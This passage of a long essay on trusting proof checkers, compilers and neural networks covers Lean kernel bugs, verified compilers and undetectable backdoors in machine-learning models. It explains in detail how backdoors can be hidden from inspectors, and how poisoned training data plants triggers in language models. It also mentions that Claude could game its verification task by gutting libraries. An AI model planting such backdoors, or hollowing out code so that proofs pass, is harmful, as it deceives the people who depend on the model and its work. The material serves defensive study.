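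Two checkers can share a flaw for several reasons. lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because it is a port of the official code. Separately written checkers can also make the same mistake, because some parts of a logic are hard for everyone to implement. nanoda is separate code in a different language, yet it and the official kernel accepted the same bogus proof when both allowed data to be extracted from a proof. A checker written in Lean also relies on Lean's runtime, where the counter overflowed. People can also use the same AI model to search each checker for flaws.

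For five of the 2026 bugs, the release notes indicate whether nanoda had the same bug, and it did in one case. Five cases are far too few to estimate a rate, especially since they come from searches aimed at the official kernel, but they give no reason to put the overlap near 1%. The first factor, P(A), may not be near 1% either. On 25 July the official kernel contained the Collatz bug, so P(A) was 1, and someone who also ran nanoda was relying entirely on nanoda.

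The two checkers together did better than either alone. A current version of nanoda rejected the Collatz proof, to which lean4lean would have been vulnerable. lean4lean is thought not to have the flaw that nanoda shared with the kernel. For each of these five bugs, at least one current checker appears to have been unaffected.

The calculation doesn't account for an attacker. For a wrong proof to get past both checkers, both must have flaws, and the same proof must pass both. This is strong protection if a prover makes only accidental mistakes. If one wrong proof in a million passes the first checker and, for unrelated reasons, one in a million passes the second, only one in 10¹² would pass both.

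An attacker can make this happen deliberately with one proof that exploits a flaw in each checker, and the flaws need not be related. Suppose one ticket inspector at the league's cup final never turns the tickets over, and another examines both sides but can't recognise a forged stamp. A ticket with a forged stamp on the back gets past both, even though they have no weakness in common. Kumar's proof worked in the same way.

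Not every pair of flaws combines like this. If the first checker misses an error that the second catches, a proof containing that error won't pass both. The most useful flaw to an attacker is a part of the input that one checker never inspects, because the attacker can fill it with whatever the other checker wrongly accepts. This is a good reason for the redundant checks that Lean added in August and September. A kernel that examines every part of its input, including parts that an earlier stage should already have checked, leaves fewer of these gaps.

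Old versions are another weakness. Once a bug in nanoda is public, an attacker can combine it with an undisclosed bug in Lean's kernel to fool anyone who hasn't updated nanoda. The Collatz proof could fool users whose copy was only a week old. The specialists who made the wager in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* want soundness bugs listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, which would help users learn they need to update.

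A user who runs several checkers also has to decide what to do when one neither accepts nor rejects the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the copy of lean4lean that came with the newest Lean could not read the older library the proof used, so he had to build a matching version. Such failures are usually harmless, but a user who habitually ignores them loses that checker's protection, and an attacker might cause one on purpose.

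### More checkers, and simpler proofs for them to check

The Lean FRO responded to the Collatz bug by promising more testing and more independent checkers. By December the Lean Kernel Arena, which collects checkers for Lean, had 36. The Lean programmer in the wager hopes that attackers will eventually be unable to get an invalid proof past so many checkers at once. Whether that happens depends on how different the checkers are, because ports of the same code tend to share bugs.

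Another approach is to make checkers easier to write. The developers have begun changing Lean's logic for this purpose, in a project they call the Kernel Logic Renovation. Breitner has also written a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates complicated inductive types into simpler ones. It uses five basic types, including the natural numbers, equality and a type of pairs, to build a model of any other inductive type. It then proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the model obeys the rules the kernel would otherwise supply. A checker that uses the translation needs built-in rules only for the basic types.

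The translation can also expose a bad definition, because no model can satisfy inconsistent rules. This tool, like nanoda, caught both exploits that the OpenAI agent built from the equality test.

The tool was a by-product of Breitner's more ambitious attempt to write what he calls a verifying checker, which justifies every step it takes in a second, simpler logic. He asked Claude to help him write it on 30 July, and chose set theory as the second logic. Each Lean type corresponds to a set, and each term to a member of the set for its type. When the checker concludes that a term e has type t, it must also prove that the set-theoretic meaning of e is a member of the meaning of t. When it simplifies e to e′, it must prove that both have the same meaning. These additional proofs show little about the checker in general, but they justify each Lean proof that it accepts.

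After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Constructing and carrying around the extra proofs took a lot of work. The checker also had to work out the types of an expression's parts again before each simplification. Suppose a proof applies the function "add 1" to the number 3, and the checker wants to replace this by 4. In Lean's type system, if the expression is well formed, then "add 1" is a function on numbers and 3 is a number. The corresponding fact about sets is only that the expression's value belongs to a certain set, which implies neither of these. Breitner calls the extra work the "certification tax", and he abandoned the program.

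### Checkers that come with a proof

A verified checker avoids repeating this overhead on every run. Its developers prove once that, for any input, it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Breitner describes this as the real fix. It would rule out mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, and if the proof also covers Lean's logic, it would address doubts about the logic itself.

Several such projects exist, and their proofs differ in scope:

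| Checker | What its correctness proof covers | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa, a prover for a logic of recursive functions | The logic, about 2,000 lines of kernel code, and the machine code of the Lisp system that runs it | The prover HOL4, which checked the proof, and a model of the processor |
| Candle, a copy of HOL Light | The logic and the whole program, down to machine code | HOL4, a model of the processor, and a set theory strong enough to interpret the logic |
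| MetaRocq's checker | A type checker for the core of Rocq's logic | Every computation in that logic ends; some of Rocq's features are missing |
| lean4lean | Lean's logic and a checker for it (unfinished) | Lean itself, which checks the proof |
| con-leche and con-ron | Two checkers for Lean proofs | Set theory |

Because of Gödel's theorem, a proof of a checker's soundness has to use something from outside the checker's own logic. MetaRocq assumes that every computation ends. For Lean, the proof can use set theory, as Breitner's first attempt did. Interpreted in set theory, the statement False is the empty set, and a proof of False would be a member of it. The empty set has no members, so a checker that respects this interpretation can't accept such a proof. Anyone who trusts ordinary set theory then has grounds to trust the checker, even if they doubt Lean's own logic. The Lean and Mathlib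 communities relied on this argument when they certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, citing the proofs behind con-leche and con-ron to answer the concern that Lean's logic might have flaws an attacker could exploit.

Which program checks the correctness proof also matters. HOL4, a different system with a different logic, checked the proofs for Milawa and Candle. lean4lean's proof is being written in Lean, so if Lean's kernel is unsound, it might accept a faulty proof that lean4lean is sound. Two safeguards reduce this risk. People can also check the proof with nanoda, and someone writing it in good faith is unlikely to trigger by accident the bugs that need a crafted input. The second safeguard is weaker if a learned component wrote the proof. According to Breitner, there were rumours in December that an AI had finished the missing theory for lean4lean but that the result was still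 unpublished. In September, nested inductive types had been among the last missing pieces.

A proof about a checker's source code also doesn't cover the programs that compile and run it. For example, no proof about the kernel's checking rules could have ruled out the overflowing counter. Milawa and Candle extend their proofs to machine code, but neither can check a Lean proof because they work in other logics. Sutherland's instructions for con-leche use Lean's own tools to build the program, so anyone who runs it still has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime unless someone verifies those too.

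A verified checker may reject or decline correct proofs, as the older versions of con-leche and con-ron did with the original proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. People therefore also have to test how much existing mathematics it can handle. In such a test, the newer con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the export.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Paulson thinks the Collatz affair has lessons for the design of proof assistants. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, recursion and fast arithmetic, while HOL Light's very small kernel has none of these. In Isabelle, code outside the kernel constructs inductive types from more basic notions. In 2011, researchers began extending this to nested types and types with infinite values, and they needed no new axioms. A mistake in that code, like a mistake in a tactic, can't produce a false theorem.

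The 2026 bugs give this argument some support. The Collatz bug and the clash of names both arose in the code for nested types, and the exploit of the equality test ended in a malformed induction rule. A kernel in the style of HOL Light has no code for nested types or induction rules. The overflowing counter does not support the argument, because any checker depends on the system that runs it.

Paulson's second complaint concerns stored proofs. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so nothing in the logic depends on which one the system keeps. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) asks why Lean keeps these massive terms at all. Milner's LCF design had already made them unnecessary.

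Lean's developers concede part of the first point. Breitner agrees that the code for nested types involves complicated bookkeeping, so he thinks bugs are more likely there. But he thinks worries about the underlying theory are exaggerated, because reducing nested types to simpler ones always seemed plausible to him. The postmortem also blames the implementation, not the logic. Supporters of large kernels also want them for speed. Their users want to write functions and run them inside proofs, and a kernel with built-in recursion and evaluation runs them much faster than one that derives every step from basic rules.

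A small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness either. Kunčar and Popescu found circular definitions in Isabelle that used mechanisms the system had added to a simple, well-understood logic. Users of an LCF system also have to trust the type system of its programming language, which isn't included in the kernel's line count.

The events of 2026 favour Lean's design of storing proofs. nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche could check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only because Lean had kept a complete record that other programs could read. Paulson's objection to the resources that stored proofs require still stands, because that record is large.

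The developers have been moving towards Paulson's view that the kernel should be small. lean-inductive-models works outside the kernel and does much of what he would like to keep out of it. For now it is an additional check, because the official kernel still has its own code for nested types. The renovation of the logic goes in the same direction.

The size of the kernel also affects how independent a second checker can be. The Lean programmer in the wager wants Lean to have a type theory that someone can write down, because at present the logic is simply whatever the kernel accepts. Anyone writing a new checker therefore has to consult the official code when a case is unclear, and may copy its mistakes. This happens more often when the logic is more complicated. lean4lean ported its treatment of inductive types, one of the hardest parts of the kernel, from the official code and copied the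 Collatz bug with it.

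## Compilers, runtimes and the model of the real system

Even six correct kernels can only establish that sumBelow, as a mathematical function, gives the right total. The number on the league secretary's screen also depends on the software and hardware that run the program.

### What runs underneath a proved program

Lean compiles a function by first translating it into C. Rocq users often extract the function instead, which means translating it into a language such as OCaml and discarding the proofs. In both cases, the compiled program calls a runtime library, which reserves memory, does arithmetic on numbers too large for the processor and opens files. The runtime calls the operating system, and the processor executes everything. A proof can cover one of these layers only through a model, a formal description of how the layer behaves, which may not match the computer that runs the program.

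Engineers who verify existing code often translate in the other direction, from the program into the proof assistant. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a Lean theorem about part of Binder, a Linux driver that passes messages between programs. The translation tool doesn't support the driver's unions, which store different kinds of data in the same memory. The theorem is therefore about code that the company rewrote without unions, with added assertions that tie its memory layout to the kernel's.

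Sometimes a team proves one program correct but runs another because the proved one is too slow. FlashProve, a prototype described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), produces cryptographic proofs that a given language model generated a given reply. It has a slow verifier with a Lean proof of correctness and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test, but the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match.

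### Two faults around a proved compression library

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the common compression library zlib, and proved it correct on their own. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes). The author used a Claude agent, and first deleted the theorems and documentation in case signs that the code was verified made the agent give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, with tools that detect invalid memory access. It also wrote 48 files modelled on past attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs it found two faults.

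One was in Lean's runtime, which allocates memory for an array by adding the size of a header to the size of the data. If a request was large enough, the sum exceeded the 64-bit limit and wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block, and the program could write past its end. When the post appeared, the flaw affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting approval.

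The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. It took the data size from a header and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual length. A tiny file could therefore make the program run out of memory and stop. The agents had proved no theorems about the parser.

The theorem above could not have ruled out either fault, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and attackers can create files without lean-zip. The faults are connected, since the unchecked size from the header reached the runtime. If the agents had proved that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains, hostile archives could not have triggered either fault this way, though the runtime flaw would still have affected other Lean programs.

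According to the post, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, had presented lean-zip as verified from end to end. The experiment refutes that claim if "end to end" includes opening an archive. The author still finds it more remarkable that the fuzzers found no memory errors in the application code.

That result is stronger evidence for the benefits of a memory-safe language than for the benefits of verification. Lean guards against out-of-range array accesses whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program, and the parser had no memory errors either. The proofs add a guarantee that decompression returns the right data, but a search for crashes barely tests this.

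### Where testers find bugs in verified software

Two older studies tested verification more directly. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs and found some in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its unverified front end. About six years of processor time revealed no wrong-code bugs in its verified optimisation passes, while the other compilers had many bugs in theirs.

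Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the model set no limit on the number's size. CompCert could therefore emit a number that didn't fit, and its proof did not rule this out. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught the mistake.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

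In both studies, the proofs removed the errors they covered, and the remaining bugs lay at or beyond the boundary of what was proved. This is a good reason to verify software, but also to test it afterwards, especially at that boundary, which testers need to be able to locate. Bhargavan, whose company makes verified libraries, wants documentation to state what the developers verified, against which specification, and what they assumed (*The strengths and limits of formal verification*, 2026).

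A written list of assumptions may make testing much more effective. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 reviewed code with 21 known logic bugs. It found 11 from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule each bug broke. In separate tests, the researchers found new flaws in the Rust compiler, macOS and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. Many software proofs assume that layers like these work.

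### What 239 no-crash proofs leave out

Anthropic and Theorem published their no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries in October 2026. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) explains how OSS-Verify, the system behind the proofs, works. It starts with a fuzz harness, a short program that a library's developers have already written to feed random bytes to the library. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V processors and adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.

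A mechanical step then generates the theorem that no input smaller than 64 MB makes this program crash, given formal models of the processor and of Linux. Claude proves the theorem in Rocq, typically in about 600,000 lines. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the new version. Claude could cheat by patching a library until it did nothing, so the developers penalise patches and audit a log of them. The work found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach.

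The theorems leave out several things that users might expect them to cover:

- **Large inputs.** The 64 MB limit is a setting, but raising it means repeating the proof.
- **Many ordinary programs.** The model covers a single thread and a program that contains all its libraries, so it excludes programs with several threads and those that load shared libraries.
- **Other processors.** Most phones and PCs don't use RISC-V. They run a different compiled version of the library, usually without the added checks. The theorem is good evidence about the source code, but anyone who applies it to a phone has to trust the phone's compiler.
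- **Other ways to use the library.** The proof covers only the calls that the harness makes.

Lim and colleagues concentrate on the last point. In their example, a library reads data in pieces from a 64-byte stream. A client that asks for 40 bytes twice should get 40 and then the remaining 24. But the library compares each request with the full 64 bytes, not with what remains, so the second call reads 40 bytes, 16 of them beyond the end of the data. The theorem about the harness is true, but it doesn't cover this bug because the harness reads only once.

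They propose harnesses that turn the input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries, but offer the proofs as open challenges because a prover must handle call sequences of any length. They wrote the faulty library to illustrate the problem, so it shows that a proved library can have such a bug but doesn't show how many of the 123 do.

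### Proofs about machine code still need a model of the machine

OSS-Verify proves its theorems about compiled code, which takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base. If the compiler introduces a crash, the theorem is false and a sound checker won't accept a proof of it. A researcher at zkSecurity avoids the compiler by having AI agents write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean.

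Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, applied this approach to xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Their theorem covers the exact bytes the build produces. It guarantees that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can respond only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. It does not guarantee that the system responds at all, or that one program can't read another's secrets. With extensive help from AI agents, they completed 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6.

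They still have to trust Rocq and their model of the computer. For the processor, they used the official RISC-V description, which is written in a language called Sail. They found a bug in that description and another in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. They wrote the models of memory and devices themselves. In their memory model, each core's writes take effect in program order. The RISC-V standard allows processors to reorder some writes, so the theorem doesn't cover every processor that meets the standard.

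Hardware engineers can check a processor against the same kind of description. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports a proof that a 32-bit processor core performs the same memory operations as its Sail specification for any stream of instructions. If someone proved a program correct on a specification and also proved that a chip's design meets that specification, a mistake in it would not harm that program on that chip, because both proofs would use the same mistaken description. The xv6 and CHERIoT-Ibex proofs can't be combined this way because they concern different processors.

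A learned component can also write the model of the real system, which is much riskier than writing the proof. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof about the compiled Arm version of the library that encrypts Signal messages. AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to connect the machine code with the model. They also drafted the model, including its definitions of Arm instructions, memory and Linux processes. If an agent misdescribes an instruction, Lean's kernel will accept theorems that are correct for the model but may be false for a real Arm processor.

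People reviewed the one percent of the code that an agent had flagged. That can be enough if it includes every definition the theorem depends on. But an ordinary program should select those definitions, because reviewers won't see any that the agent fails to flag. Comparing the behavior of the drafted instructions with that of a real chip on the same inputs would be a useful further check.

### Thompson's compiler and its learned successors

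Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading a program's source code is not enough to trust the program. He imagined a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this trick, so he added a second one that inserts both tricks whenever the compiler compiles its own source. After compiling this version once, he could delete both tricks from the source. The compiled version would still insert them into any new compiler built with it, even though the source code of both the compiler and the login program was clean. A proof that the login program's source accepts only the right passwords would not help, since the compiler adds the secret one afterwards.

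A neural network that translates programs poses a harder version of the same problem. An investigator could compare the machine code of Thompson's compiler with its source code, but a network's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and there is no readable program to compare them with. Faults could also pass from one generation to the next, without anyone intending it, if developers train a new model on an older model's output or use the older model to write the tools that build its successor. Thompson's argument shows only that this is possible.

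Verified compilation is one reply. CompCert's developers proved once that its verified passes preserve a program's behaviour, so users don't have to check each output of those passes. The proofs take a lot of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts them at eight times the length of the compiler. CompCert is itself built using Rocq's extraction and an OCaml compiler, either of which could insert a backdoor like Thompson's. Ramana Kumar and colleagues closed this gap in 2014 for CakeML, the verified compiler on which Candle depends. They used the proof assistant HOL4 to compute, inside its logic, what the compiler produces from its own source code. The resulting theorem covers the compiler's machine code, though users still have to trust HOL4 and whatever compiled it.

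Another response is to check each of the compiler's outputs, either by translation validation or by a proof about the final bytes. The compiler then needs no more trust than any other tool whose output is checked. A login program that accepted a secret password would fail the check, provided the specification forbids accepting any password but the user's own.

David A. Wheeler developed a third reply, diverse double-compiling, in the 2000s. Suppose a supplier provides a compiler's source code and a binary that the supplier says the compiler built from that source. An auditor compiles the source with an unrelated compiler, then compiles the source again with the resulting compiler. The first result can differ from the supplier's binary because different compilers generate different instructions. But the two should behave the same way, so the second result should match the supplier's binary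 byte for byte. If it does, the binary corresponds to the source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick.

This method can test a compiler written by an AI model, because such a compiler has source code and can give the same output every time. It can't test a model that does the compiling itself, because there is no source code from which to rebuild the model. The comparison is weaker if the same model wrote both compilers.

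### When a learned translator may go unaudited

The same learned tool can be inside or outside the trusted computing base, depending on what happens to its output:

| What the learned tool does | Use it unaudited? | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles a program whose machine code someone then proves correct | Yes | The specification, the proof checker and the model of the machine |
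| Compiles a program, and a checker compares each output with the source | Yes | The checker and its models of both languages |
| Compiles a program that then has to pass tests | No | The output itself |
| Writes a compiler and a proof that it is correct | Yes, if another trusted tool builds it | The theorem, the definitions of both languages and the tool that builds the compiler |
| Writes runtime or shim code without a proof | No | The code itself |
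| Translates existing code into a proof assistant | No, unless a checker compares the two versions | The translation, or the checker |
| Drafts the model of a processor or operating system | No | Every definition that the theorem uses |

Most checks compare the results of two programs and ignore how long they take, so a "yes" in the table rarely covers timing. A learned compiler could therefore preserve every result of an encryption program but make its running time depend on the secret key, which an attacker who measures that time could exploit. Developers who care about this need a check that covers timing, or have to audit the compiler's output.

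If the checker rejects an output, the developers can use an ordinary compiler instead and accept a slower program. They should run its output through the same checker, or that compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base.

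## The argument for shrinking the learned part of the trusted stack

A learned compiler whose output nobody checks belongs to the trusted computing base. So does a neural network that reads the camera images for a car's brakes. The case for keeping such networks out of the base goes like this:

1. People should rely on a trusted part only if they can specify what it must do, inspect how it works, or check each of its outputs.
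2. A large trained network usually allows none of these well enough.
3. Networks make errors, and an adversary can search for them.
4. Trust should therefore rest on as little learned machinery as possible.

### Testing the premises

Taken literally, the first premise is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it works, because it had a good record. A post office can rely on a network that misread one postcode in 10,000 during a long trial, provided new envelopes resemble those in the trial. A record is much less useful when somebody gains from an error, because an attacker will choose inputs unlike any in the trial. So the premise is most convincing for parts that people have a reason to attack, such as a proof checker or a login program.

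Whether people can specify and check a network depends on its size and its job. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that checks properties of neural networks, and applied it to an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the system's networks had 300 hidden units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could write safety requirements as inequalities. Reluplex proved some of the requirements and found inputs that violated others. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that solver-based provers stall on networks with billions of parameters. A network's job can also be an obstacle, because nobody knows how to write a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one.

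There is good evidence that attackers can find a network's errors. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They defeated six completely and one partly. Attackers can search conventional code for bugs too, as the Lean kernel bugs showed. But a programmer who learns of such a bug can usually find the faulty lines and change only those, as Lean's developers did with the Collatz bug. Retraining a network to correct one error may change its answers elsewhere, so its developers have to repeat their tests.

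The conclusion goes a little further than the premises support. If engineers replaced a good sign-reading network with hand-written rules that missed one in ten stop signs, the car would contain less learned machinery but be more dangerous. The premises support a weaker rule, that a network should stay out of the trusted base whenever a replacement or a check can do the job about as well.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

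The best theoretical support for the argument comes from work on whether inspecting a network can reveal a backdoor, a hidden way to control its output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company returns an accurate network with a backdoor. For a fee, it tells rejected customers how to change a few digits of their application so that the network approves it.

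In one construction, the company uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The company treats most of the application as the message and puts the signature in a few unimportant digits. It adds a small circuit beside the honest network that checks the signature and, if it is valid, overrides the network's decision. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one on which the networks with and without the circuit differ.

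This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography does. An expert who reads the weights might notice the signature-checking circuit, but still couldn't produce an application that triggers it. The bank also can't count on further training to remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, by adding one layer, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) leaves it unchanged.

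Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads every weight. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes

sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input. An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a bell curve and trains only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer first picks a secret vector k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore moves every cosine by some whole turns and about half a turn more:

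cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 3.5, the new value is cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

An inspector would have to tell these gᵢ from honestly generated ones, which no efficient program can do if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have good reason to think it is, because a fast solution would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids that newer encryption methods rely on. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could therefore demand a proof that the training ran as agreed and still receive a backdoored network, unless the proof also covered the source of the randomness.

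### How far the backdoor results reach

The cosine construction has serious limits. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find k. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the hidden-weight constructions of 2022 cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that nobody had evaluated them on a real architecture. More damagingly, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that anyone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the cosine network than those the key provides. The key therefore gives the malicious trainer no special power.

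Bogdanov and colleagues repair this for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. A trainer who chooses the matrix dishonestly can change any input considerably and still get almost the same output, but nobody without the trainer's secret key can do anything comparable in a reasonable time. Honest and backdoored networks are so statistically similar that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

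The theory applies less directly to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to them, but only if honest developers also scramble their networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, which is far too slow to use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether anyone can hide a backdoor in a general network from an inspector who sees all the weights.

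Planting the cosine backdoor takes no special equipment. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two ordinary Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored networks. The tests are weak evidence of undetectability, since a cleverer test might find one, and the team did not try to reproduce the argument that rules out such a test.

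A more common kind of backdoor comes from poisoned training data, where the attacker mislabels examples that contain a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method can't give the attacker the same advantage. If a network can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with equally many such examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction improved together, but when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger, and reading the weights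 does not provide them.

This shows that, for some kinds of network, inspection can't replace trust in whoever did the training, though it doesn't show that the networks people use today contain such backdoors. The second premise is therefore strongest for networks from an outside supplier. A bank that trains its own network with its own random numbers still has to deal with ordinary errors, but not with a backdoor planted by a supplier.

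### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggested a defence in 2022. The bank could make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, run the network on them and average the results, so that a tiny signature no longer has an effect. But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

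*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness in this defence. An attacker who cares about one application can corrupt the network's answers for every application near it, so averaging nearby answers returns the corrupted one. The network's overall accuracy hardly changes, because few applications are affected.

They propose querying the network on distant inputs instead. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To get the answer for a suspicious x, the defender picks r at random, queries the network on x + r and r, and subtracts. Neither query is near x, so corrupting the answers there doesn't help an attacker. The full method chooses queries that each look like an ordinary input, and combines many answers in case a few are wrong. Other versions handle rules close to polynomials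 and some simple yes-or-no rules.

The defence makes an assumption about what the network is meant to learn, but none about the network itself. This fits the argument for shrinking the learned part, because the network is no longer trusted on any particular input. But the defence helps only where people know the general form of the right answer, and nobody has such a formula for recognising pedestrians.

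### A network and the code it writes

The premises are about networks that run in the trusted path. They don't apply in the same way to an ordinary program that a network wrote. Once the program exists, the network can be switched off, and people can read the program, test it on chosen inputs, change one line or prove a theorem about it.

One checker in the Lean Kernel Arena is entirely the work of an AI agent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a project by Paulo Matos, who had Claude Code write the checker in his new programming language, Vow. The description calls the checker sound by construction on what it accepts, and says that it declines anything it doesn't support. The Arena's tests gave these results:

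| What a correct checker should do | Number of tests | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the file | 97 | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| Accept the file | 150 | 116 | 1 | 33 |

Both files it wrongly accepted contain faulty inductive types, the part of Lean's logic behind the Collatz bug. A wrong acceptance doesn't always let an attacker prove a false statement, but it does show that the description is too generous. The checker also ran out of time on Mathlib. For comparison, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* lists no wrong verdicts for a checker written from scratch in Rust, which declined five tests and finished Mathlib in 36.8 minutes.

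The Vow checker is not yet reliable enough to use alone, but the tests show which files it fails on. Its source is public, so a programmer can look for the cause, repair it and add the case to the tests. A proof of soundness would also cover files that nobody has thought to test. If a neural network gave the verdicts directly, the same tests would still reveal its three mistakes, but a programmer would have no faulty line of code to correct.

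The code must be readable, because an AI system can also write code that nobody can follow. As in Philipp's hypothetical backdoors, a checker may even satisfy its formal specification and still do something harmful that the specification does not mention. A customer can refuse a program for being obscure, but applying that standard to neural networks would rule out nearly all of them.

### Four ways to shrink the learned part

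One way to shrink the learned part of the trusted stack is to make the network supply a certificate with each answer. If a learned optimiser rewrites code without one, its users have to trust the network. Trivet requires a Lean proof, so its users have to trust Lean's kernel, the model of LLVM and the program that writes the theorem, but not the language model. It is much slower than Alive2, typically taking almost eight minutes for easy optimisations that Alive2 checks in under a second.

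Where a network can't produce certificates, engineers can sometimes use it to train a simpler program and then discard it. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama did this for a toy version of the video game Pong in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They recorded the network's move in each situation and fitted a decision tree, a chain of simple questions such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. Then they let the tree play, recorded the moves the network would have made in the new situations the tree reached, and fitted the tree again. The fitting gave more weight to situations in which a wrong move would do more harm.

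A solver can analyse such a tree, and it proved that this one never loses the toy game. The tree also played as well as the network it replaced. People still have to trust the solver, the formal model of the game, and whatever supplies the positions of the ball and paddle, which the tree receives as numbers. If those numbers had to come from camera images, a network would probably have to extract them, and a learned network would again be part of the trusted base.

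If the network has to keep running, a verified monitor can limit what it does. Take a car that drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. It can brake at b metres per second squared and accelerate at a. A network controls the car, and every T seconds a monitor decides whether to leave it in charge until the next check. The monitor assumes the worst, which is full acceleration for T seconds followed by braking. It leaves the network in charge only if

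vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d,

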